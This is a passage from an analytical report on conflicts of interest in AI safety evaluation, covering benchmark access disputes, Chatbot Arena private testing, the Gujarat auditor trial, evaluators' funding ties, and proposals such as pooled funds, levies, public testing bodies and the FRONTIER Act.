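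Tier 4, a set of much harder problems that Epoch added later, provides better evidence on whether early access to the problems inflated scores. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems Epoch used for scoring, and Epoch held back the other 20. In January 2026, Epoch reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see (18 percent) and 10 of the 20 it could not (50 percent). A model trained on the problems OpenAI could see should have done better on those, so the result counts against the suspicion that OpenAI was training on the answers. However, the sample is small, one group may be easier, and the result doesn't show how o3 got its score in 2024.

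Scores have risen considerably since the dispute. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 50 percent on the original three tiers and 38 percent on Tier 4. OpenAI and its competitors have since released stronger models.

Epoch AI now publishes a list of the companies it works for and promises to disclose any industry sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data. It has also started a collection of unsolved problems, with a pilot funded by Schmidt Sciences. Nobody can leak the solution to an unsolved problem, which removes one of a payer's advantages. But OpenAI is still involved as the client for the software that verifies the answers.

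### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A company can also gain an advantage if it can take a test many times in private. Chatbot Arena, LMArena's public leaderboard, shows a user two anonymous models' answers to the same question and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings similar to those in chess. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, it should win a vote with probability:

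p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a few large developers could test many unreleased versions and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the highest-rated of several versions can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and random error in their ratings has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will, on average, be about 20 points too high. A real lead of 20 points would mean winning 53 percent of votes, a small advantage that could still change the order of closely matched models. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, the copies' ratings differed by 17 points.

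Large developers also received much more of the data. The study estimated that OpenAI got 20.4 percent of it and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7 percent. When the researchers trained a model on more of the data, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

LMArena replied that it had announced its policy on private testing in March 2024, that any developer could test models privately, and that doing so helped developers release the version people liked best. It also objected that the 112 percent gain came from an automated test, not the leaderboard. It argued that private testing inflated ratings only slightly, because a released model keeps collecting new votes, which gradually correct a lucky score.

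The last argument is sound if the developer releases the version it tested. In April 2025, Meta promoted the second-place LMArena ranking of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

The study has its own conflict of interest, since many of its authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. It covers a period before LMArena became a business that sells private tests, so the advantages it found did not depend on fees. A leaderboard needs popular models to attract voters, which gives their developers influence even if they pay nothing, and fees could add to that influence.

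### Auditors' pay in Gujarat

Neither case shows what would have happened with a different payer. An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat does. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial involving 473 plants. The control group kept choosing and paying its auditors. For 233 plants, picked at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

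- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and set it high enough to cover proper measurement.
- They sent other engineers to remeasure a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), when 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80 percent less likely to wrongly report that a plant met the limit. The plants they audited responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

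Some auditing firms worked in both groups and were more honest in the reformed one, so the old system's false reports did not come merely from a few dishonest firms.

A simple inequality helps explain why the reforms worked. Let q be the chance that a client leaves after an unfavourable report, V the value of its future business, d the chance that someone catches a false report, and L what the auditor would then lose. An auditor who cared only about money would gain from a false report if:

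q · V > d · L

Random assignment and central payment bring q close to zero, because the plant no longer decides whether to hire the auditor again. Remeasurement raises d. A larger fee from the same client would neither lower q nor raise d, and might make the problem worse by raising V.

AI evaluators face similar pressures. V is mainly future contracts for an evaluator that charges fees, but it can be future access to models and staff for one that works for free. Refusing money therefore removes only part of the pressure.

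The effect is probably not the same size in AI evaluation. Auditors in Gujarat often charged less than honest measurement cost, and few people outside the regulator read their reports. Leading AI evaluators publish under their own names, and other researchers examine their methods. Repeating a measurement, however, would often be harder in AI. A second team can rerun a hacking test on a released model, but it needs the company's permission to check what an embedded evaluator found in internal records.

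There is also less to check an AI evaluator's report against. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator with power over the plants, whereas reports on AI risk often depend on judgement. The trial did not test donations, and it changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new payer.

### Accenture's ties to Anthropic

Accenture has closer ties to Anthropic than an ordinary contractor does. Anthropic pays it to supply embedded evaluators. Accenture is also a major customer, as the largest user of Claude Code, and it helps sell Anthropic's products to other businesses.

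Anthropic announced its sales partnership with Accenture in December 2025, nine months before the evaluation deal. The companies formed a joint business group to help large organisations move from small trials of Claude to full use. Accenture also made Anthropic one of a select group of strategic partners and built a dedicated practice around Claude. It therefore makes money when its clients adopt Claude, and a report that cast doubt on Claude's safety could hurt its sales.

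The arrangement is hard to reconcile with the standard Anthropic set out in October 2026. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture would probably answer that it does not depend on Anthropic. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's planned spending on independent evaluation, the money would make up about 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion.

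But a client that provides a small part of a firm's revenue can still matter a great deal to the people who serve it. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The case, which Koivula and Tlaie cite, illustrates the danger, but it does not show how often payment changes an auditor's findings.

American rules for financial auditors bar direct business relationships between an auditor and the company it audits, apart from ordinary purchases. Under similar rules for AI evaluators, Accenture could perhaps keep buying Claude Code, but it could not both run a joint business group with Anthropic and evaluate it.

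Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Working with both makes Accenture less dependent on either and less likely to favour one of them, but it still has an interest in businesses buying more AI. Accenture could reduce the conflict by strictly separating the evaluators at Faculty, its specialist AI business, from the consultants who sell Claude. So far the worry is about Accenture's incentives, not about any finding it has changed or withheld.

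### What other evaluators accept

METR has some of the strictest funding rules in the field. It has tightened them over time and now bans gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, METR said in March 2026 that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and the people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk. METR added that it usually applied tighter limits in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality and its reputation for it.

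METR's conflict-of-interest policy requires it to disclose, in its reports on companies, any conflicts it cannot remove. In the policy, METR states that it has never accepted payment for an assessment that identifies a company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite view of fees. It believes evaluators deserve fair pay and generally asks its clients for the market rate. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome, and does not accept separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in a company cannot take part in evaluating it. These rules prevent a client from paying for a particular result, but a client that receives a critical report can still pay in full and hire a different evaluator next time.

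| Evaluator | What it gets from AI companies | Main safeguard | Main remaining conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Free use of models | Refuses money from companies and gifts from their employees | Needs the companies' permission for access |
| Apollo Research | Fees at market rates | Accepts no fee that depends on the result | May hope for repeat business |
| Epoch AI | Fees for benchmarks, evaluations and consulting | Seeks full editorial independence and discloses sponsors | Owns some AI shares |
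| Accenture | Fees for evaluation, and income from helping businesses use AI | Works with competing AI companies | Makes money when clients adopt Claude |

METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens. Gyges argues that this means it is not fully independent, because tokens are what the companies sell and so are worth money. The argument has some force, although METR could pay for most of its routine tests without free tokens.

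Gyges objects mainly to personal ties, citing METR's own disclosures. METR has written that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be disqualified. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest.

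That would be a reasonable step, since a funding rule does not cover friendships. But Gyges does not identify a finding that METR changed because of a friendship. Some closeness may also be hard to avoid in such a small field, where the people with the expertise to judge a company's safety work have often worked alongside those who do it.

### Does METR depend on Anthropic's share price?

In September 2026, the Substack author Kevin Bass made a more specific charge in a post on X (kevinnbass, 2026). Bass argued that METR cannot assess Anthropic independently because METR's funding depends on Anthropic's success. The alleged chain begins with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who invested early in Anthropic and put the shares into Good Ventures. Good Ventures pays for most of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends and, according to Bass, supports the organisations that fund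 METR. Bass called for an investigation by Congress, and the post drew nearly five million views. Protos reported the charge without checking whether it was true.

The first part is largely right. Moskovitz has confirmed that "our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation" and denied any personal benefit. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved the shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, and in November estimated their value at $500 million. Forbes later put the donated stake at up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic. By that estimate, the shares would be worth at most $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, though Bass describes them as worth more.

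Bass also claimed that these shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio, which is much less certain. The foundation's latest tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and does not name Anthropic, because it groups private investments into broad categories. If the foundation valued the shares at $500 million in that filing and they later rose to $7.7 billion, its total assets would be about $17.3 billion, and Anthropic would account for 45 percent of them. The real percentage could be higher or lower, depending on the size of the stake and how the other investments have performed. Anthropic's success has probably made the foundation much richer.

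Good Ventures could keep operating if Anthropic failed. In the year to June 2024, before Moskovitz and Tuna donated the shares, it had $7.9 billion in assets and spent $377 million on charitable work, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. A fall in Anthropic's share price would leave less money for future grants, but the foundation could still support a large field.

The link to METR is the weakest part of the charge. METR's published list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, and METR's first large institutional funding came from the Audacious Project. The list gives no amounts and includes "many others", so indirect support remains possible.

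Gyges describes a possible indirect funding route to METR. Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. More recently, Gyges writes, METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that the funder meant the money for METR all along, but acknowledges having no proof. Coefficient's known $10 million grant to RAND was for RAND's part of its joint work with METR, so it is unclear how much METR got. Even the full amount would equal only 14 percent of the $71 million in commitments METR announced in August. No evidence supports Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

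Some of METR's listed donors have clearer ties to Anthropic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round. Jane Street, a trading firm where some of METR's donors work, has also invested in Anthropic. METR's published rule covers gifts from AI companies' employees, but evidently allows gifts from people and organisations connected to the companies' investors. Nobody outside METR can tell how much this matters without knowing how much each donor gave, and METR could answer much of the criticism by publishing those amounts.

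Bass's argument applies better to two other organisations. Epoch AI gets nearly all of its listed donations from Coefficient and invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. Redwood Research is the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident with METR. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. A foundation that owns Anthropic shares was therefore a major funder of an organisation investigating Anthropic's main competitor. In principle, that could encourage harsher findings about OpenAI, although OpenAI itself chose Redwood.

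Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but the links between the two are personal as well as financial. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. People also move between funders and evaluators, as Ajeya Cotra did from Open Philanthropy to METR. According to its general guide for applicants, Coefficient Giving requires grant investigators to disclose relatives, close friends, former employers and financial interests that overlap with their grants, and to update the list at least once a year. Disclosure helps colleagues notice conflicts, but it cannot make the views within a small group more varied.

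METR's published work gives little sign that these ties make it protect Anthropic. In October and November 2026, it criticised the company's monitoring and questioned whether its models had stayed below an important threshold. It also agreed with Anthropic both times that the risk of catastrophe was low. These reviews are an imperfect test, because METR published them after Bass's accusation, when it had a reason to show its independence. A better test would compare how METR and an evaluator without such ties judged the same evidence.

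### Donations from Anthropic's staff

Such ties could soon become much larger. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, used Forbes' estimate that each owned about 1.8 percent of the company. The pledges were worth roughly $38 billion at the company's $380 billion valuation at the time, and would be worth about $97 billion at a $965 billion valuation if the co-founders' holdings stayed the same.

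Karnofsky has written that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Anthropic's policy, which Karnofsky helped develop, requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. A reviewer whose future budget depends on gifts of Anthropic shares would find it hard to meet that requirement. FAR.AI, which builds tests of manipulation, had no published policy on donations from AI companies' employees when Transformer looked into this.

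Donors might affect which organisations grow without influencing any particular report. Transformer considers groups whose evaluations fit into Anthropic's safety policy likely recipients, and expects groups that want to stop AI development to get little. An honest evaluator could still have grown because its donors share its view of the risks. Coefficient has acknowledged that its own dominance creates a similar problem, and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots.

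METR's ban on gifts from AI companies' employees protects it from the most direct form of this influence, but indirect gifts are harder to exclude. METR receives money from the Astralis Foundation and from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, and Transformer names both organisations as likely beneficiaries of Anthropic employees' giving. An employee could donate to a pooled fund without mentioning METR, and the fund's managers could later choose to support METR. To keep such money out, METR would have to ask where each fund's donations came from.

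## Would pooled, compulsory or public money work better?

A compulsory fund that assigned evaluators to AI companies would probably do the most to remove the payer's influence, but no government appears to have created one. The main American rules and proposals of 2026 let a company choose and pay its own auditor. Public testing avoids that conflict of interest. It works fairly well in Britain, where the government has just raised the budget, and much less well in the United States, where officials have stopped the testing centre from publishing its results.

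The table compares four alternatives to a private contract. The last row shows the licensed audits in the main American bill.

| Design | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Who sees the report | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pool | AI companies, perhaps with donors | The fund | Depends on the fund's rules | The company can ignore it or stop contributing |
| Compulsory levy | AI companies, by law | A public or independent body, possibly at random | The regulator, and the public if the law requires it | The regulator can act, and the company has to keep paying |
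| Direct public testing | Taxpayers | Nobody, because government staff run the tests | The government, which decides what to publish | In Britain, only advice |
| Public contracts to nonprofits | Taxpayers | The public body | The public body | In the EU, the AI Office can restrict or withdraw the model |
| Licensed private audit | The company | The company, from a list of licensed firms | Regulators, with a redacted version of some reports for the public | The government can suspend the model in an emergency |

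### Koivula and Tlaie's common fund

Koivula and Tlaie take their model from German boiler inspection. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, the name of the inspection bodies that now certify cars and medical devices. Their plan for AI has six steps:

1. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the AI Safety Fund, brings the companies together and provides the first money.
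2. Each leading company then contributes 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Donors can add to the fund.
3. An independent nonprofit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It decides which assessors qualify and which methods they may use.
4. The fund chooses the assessors and pays them, and the companies give them enough access to do the work.
5. Assessors move on from a company after a set period. They have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliate face penalties.
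6. In the longer run, official bodies accredit assessors, and insurers charge less to companies that undergo credible assessments. Clear liability for harm gives developers a reason to want that insurance.

When Koivula and Tlaie wrote in July 2025, leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million, similar to what a large American company pays its financial auditors. Five companies paying $30 million each would raise $150 million a year. That would pay for about 300 people at METR's highest advertised salary, more than eight times METR's staff. The fund would probably run short of qualified people before it ran short of money.

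The plan's main weakness is that companies could leave. If a company that paid $50 million into a $150 million fund quit after a bad report, the fund would lose a third of its income. An assessor would no longer depend on a single client, but the fund's managers would have a reason to keep the largest contributors happy. Penalties for retaliation would not help much, because a voluntary fund has little power over a company that has left it.

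Contributors could also gain control of the fund. Koivula and Tlaie point to the Meridian Institute, which first ran the AI Safety Fund, as a precedent for independent management. But Meridian closed, and the companies' association took over the fund. A founding charter could guard against this by requiring any new manager to be independent.

Anthropic agrees with part of the argument. When it announced that it would pay Accenture directly for embedded evaluation, it said it was doing so because the work was urgent, and that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources" (AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). It also acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). This stated preference does not commit Anthropic to pay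 into a new fund.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that, to be independent, evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier AI companies. Accenture, which helps sell Claude to other businesses, would not meet that standard even if a common fund paid its fees.

### A levy with assigned evaluators

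A government could make the contributions compulsory, so that no company could stop paying after a bad report. The best evidence for this design is the pollution trial in Gujarat, where auditors became far more honest after several reforms, including central payment and random assignment.

Random assignment would be harder in AI because evaluators specialise. A levy body could not send Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, to judge whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. If only one or two organisations are qualified in a subject, there is little to randomise. Regular rotation, which Koivula and Tlaie borrow from British rules for auditing listed companies, has the same problem. The body could spend part of the levy on training new evaluators, but they would not be ready for years.

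Companies that cannot leave might try to influence the levy body. They would probably help write its rules, since they know the technology best, and could push for eligibility criteria that exclude their harshest critics. The usual remedies are to give outsiders seats on the board, publish every assignment and keep companies out of individual decisions. These measures work less well in a small field where most experts know people at the companies.

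A levy would also not give evaluators enough access or time. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give the nonprofit SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but provided four. AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its assessment, and a different payer would not have changed that. A law creating a levy would also have to set minimum conditions for testing.

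This design would burden small developers less than most other designs, because the payment grows with capital spending. At Koivula and Tlaie's rate, a company with $100 million in capital spending would pay $50,000.

### Public testing in Britain and the United States

Britain's AISI is the best-funded public body that tests advanced models. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* reports that AISI received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would cover almost two years at AISI's current budget.

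The American centre, which the Trump administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, enough to pay about 20 people at METR's top salary. Its appropriation has stayed the same for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total at about $15 million, because the centre also has a $10 million loan spread over two years. AISI has almost six times that total and more than three times the centre's staff.

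Transformer found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by the American centre.

More money would help the centre recruit. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector. A bill that has passed a House committee would give the centre $20 million a year. House budget rules kept the committee from going higher, according to Transformer. The bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

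Even $100 million would not protect the centre from political control. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Founders Pledge notes that on 2 June Trump ordered the government to test frontier models' hacking abilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access. The same month, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, even though the order should have made the centre more important.

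By November the centre still had no permanent head, and a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026)). Critics worry that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

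Obernolte's bill would write the centre's duties into law, which would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it attract staff. But officials could still withhold an unwelcome result unless the law also required publication. A levy could protect the centre's budget from annual cuts, but it would not stop officials from withholding results either.

Britain has had the opposite experience so far. Founders Pledge warned in 2026 that political support for AISI had weakened and that a government could quickly dismantle it. AISI's budget then went up. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) argues that managing AI's risks will give investors confidence and encourage people to use the technology. A government that sees safety testing as good for growth has less reason to cut it, although a later government may disagree.

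AISI has no direct power to regulate companies, so it depends on their cooperation. Public funding also does not necessarily end a public body's reliance on AI companies. Alongside AISI's extra money, the government announced £165 million for a biosecurity programme, which will also receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. The credits are not a payment for testing, since the programme's new laboratory will use AI to track biological threats.

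### The EU's contracts with nonprofits

The EU's AI Office buys some of its expertise from outside. Besides METR, it uses FAR.AI, which works for its consortium on manipulation, and a six-month task force at Apart Research.

This design separates the evaluator from the company better than most. The Office picks the evaluator, receives the results and can act on them. But FAR.AI and Apart also needed $700,000 from Founders Pledge to do the work in time. It is unclear whether the public money was too little or would have come too late.

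Donors helped decide which tests a regulator would have ready. Another donor might have preferred tests on hacking or biology to tests on manipulation. The problem extends beyond the EU. According to Founders Pledge, the British and American testing bodies also have to rely on outside expertise to fulfil their basic mandates.

Slow procurement would make this worse. techUK, a British trade association, argues that the design of government contracts is a persistent barrier for firms that want public work. Delay is especially harmful in AI. At the pace AISI estimated in February, if a contract took nine months to arrange, models would be able to handle hacking tasks almost four times as long when work began as when the process started.

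A public body can reduce the delay by hiring an evaluator for several years and choosing the tests as new models appear. Donors can fund urgent work in the meantime, but if they do so routinely, the public body has less reason to pay the full cost.

### What the new rules require

American companies face the nearest deadline under September's White House Accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. On 3 December, the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

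The Accord provides no public money for the audits. Each company picks its own auditor, who reports to the company's board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no common testing method and names no government-appointed auditor. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but the administration has not said how it will check that companies comply. A company could therefore meet the December deadline with a narrow audit that the public never sees.

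California has started by regulating the auditors, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of their sponsors, said that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The laws do not require AI developers to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, although the CBS headline suggests they do. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register.

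Registered auditors must not have financial or business interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They must not review their own earlier work, or assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject at the company in the past 12 months. A second, voluntary tier will certify more specialised auditors, who must disclose funding sources that bear on their independence.

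Developers have a modest incentive to take part, because if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Another new California law goes further and requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots (Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*).

Koivula and Tlaie write that the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, goes further than the act by requiring independent assessments in certain situations. They found no suitable way to fund the growing demand for these assessments.

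### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would turn outside audits into a legal duty for the largest American developers. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July. It has two levels of audit:

- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework.
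- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organisation". This verifier would continually assess whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

Verifiers could see unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Evaluators now have to negotiate for that access. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days unless the government made a new finding.

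The bill includes no common fund. Developers would hire their own verifiers and could pay them, though neither side could hold a financial interest in the other. With fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, a year without a verifier could cost a developer $365 million, many times what Koivula and Tlaie would charge a large company. But a developer could avoid the fine by hiring a lenient verifier.

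Congress has not passed the bill. In September it was in committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). OpenAI supports compulsory independent audits but has not endorsed the rest of the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

### Would compulsory audits be any good?

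Supporters of the bill expect licensing to prevent weak audits. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier approved a model that turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that helped draft the bill, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods because they could lose their licences for poor work.

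This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but the threat may be remote because catastrophes are rare. A careless verifier could keep its licence for years before anyone noticed its errors. Regular rechecks by a second verifier, like the random ones in Gujarat, could catch those errors much sooner.

The standard is also vague. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest experts could disagree widely about both, and a verifier that wanted to keep its client could nearly always find large enough benefits. Regulations would set minimum requirements for the assessments, but the assessments would still require judgement.

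A different worry is that there will be too few verifiers. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentary newsletter Amuse on X, warns that if only a handful of firms qualify and appointments take months, the shortage could work like a ban on new competitors. It accepts that the bill spares the smallest developers. A company would need a licensed verifier only after reaching both $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, so the immediate burden would fall on firms that can afford it. Verifiers could subcontract specialised work, and the government's auditors would report every year on the state of the market. Still, a growing developer that crossed the threshold might have to wait for a verifier while its larger rivals already had one.

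Some lawmakers doubt that private audits are enough. The Democrat Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. Companies would then no longer have a say in who reviews them, but the American centre could hardly do the work on $10 million a year. Fathom sees a different gap in the bill, and wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

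Congress could combine the bill with a levy by letting the Commerce Department collect the fees and assign verifiers from the licensed list, so developers would no longer choose their own. But the department also houses the testing centre that has stopped publishing its results, so the power to assign verifiers would need protection from political pressure too.
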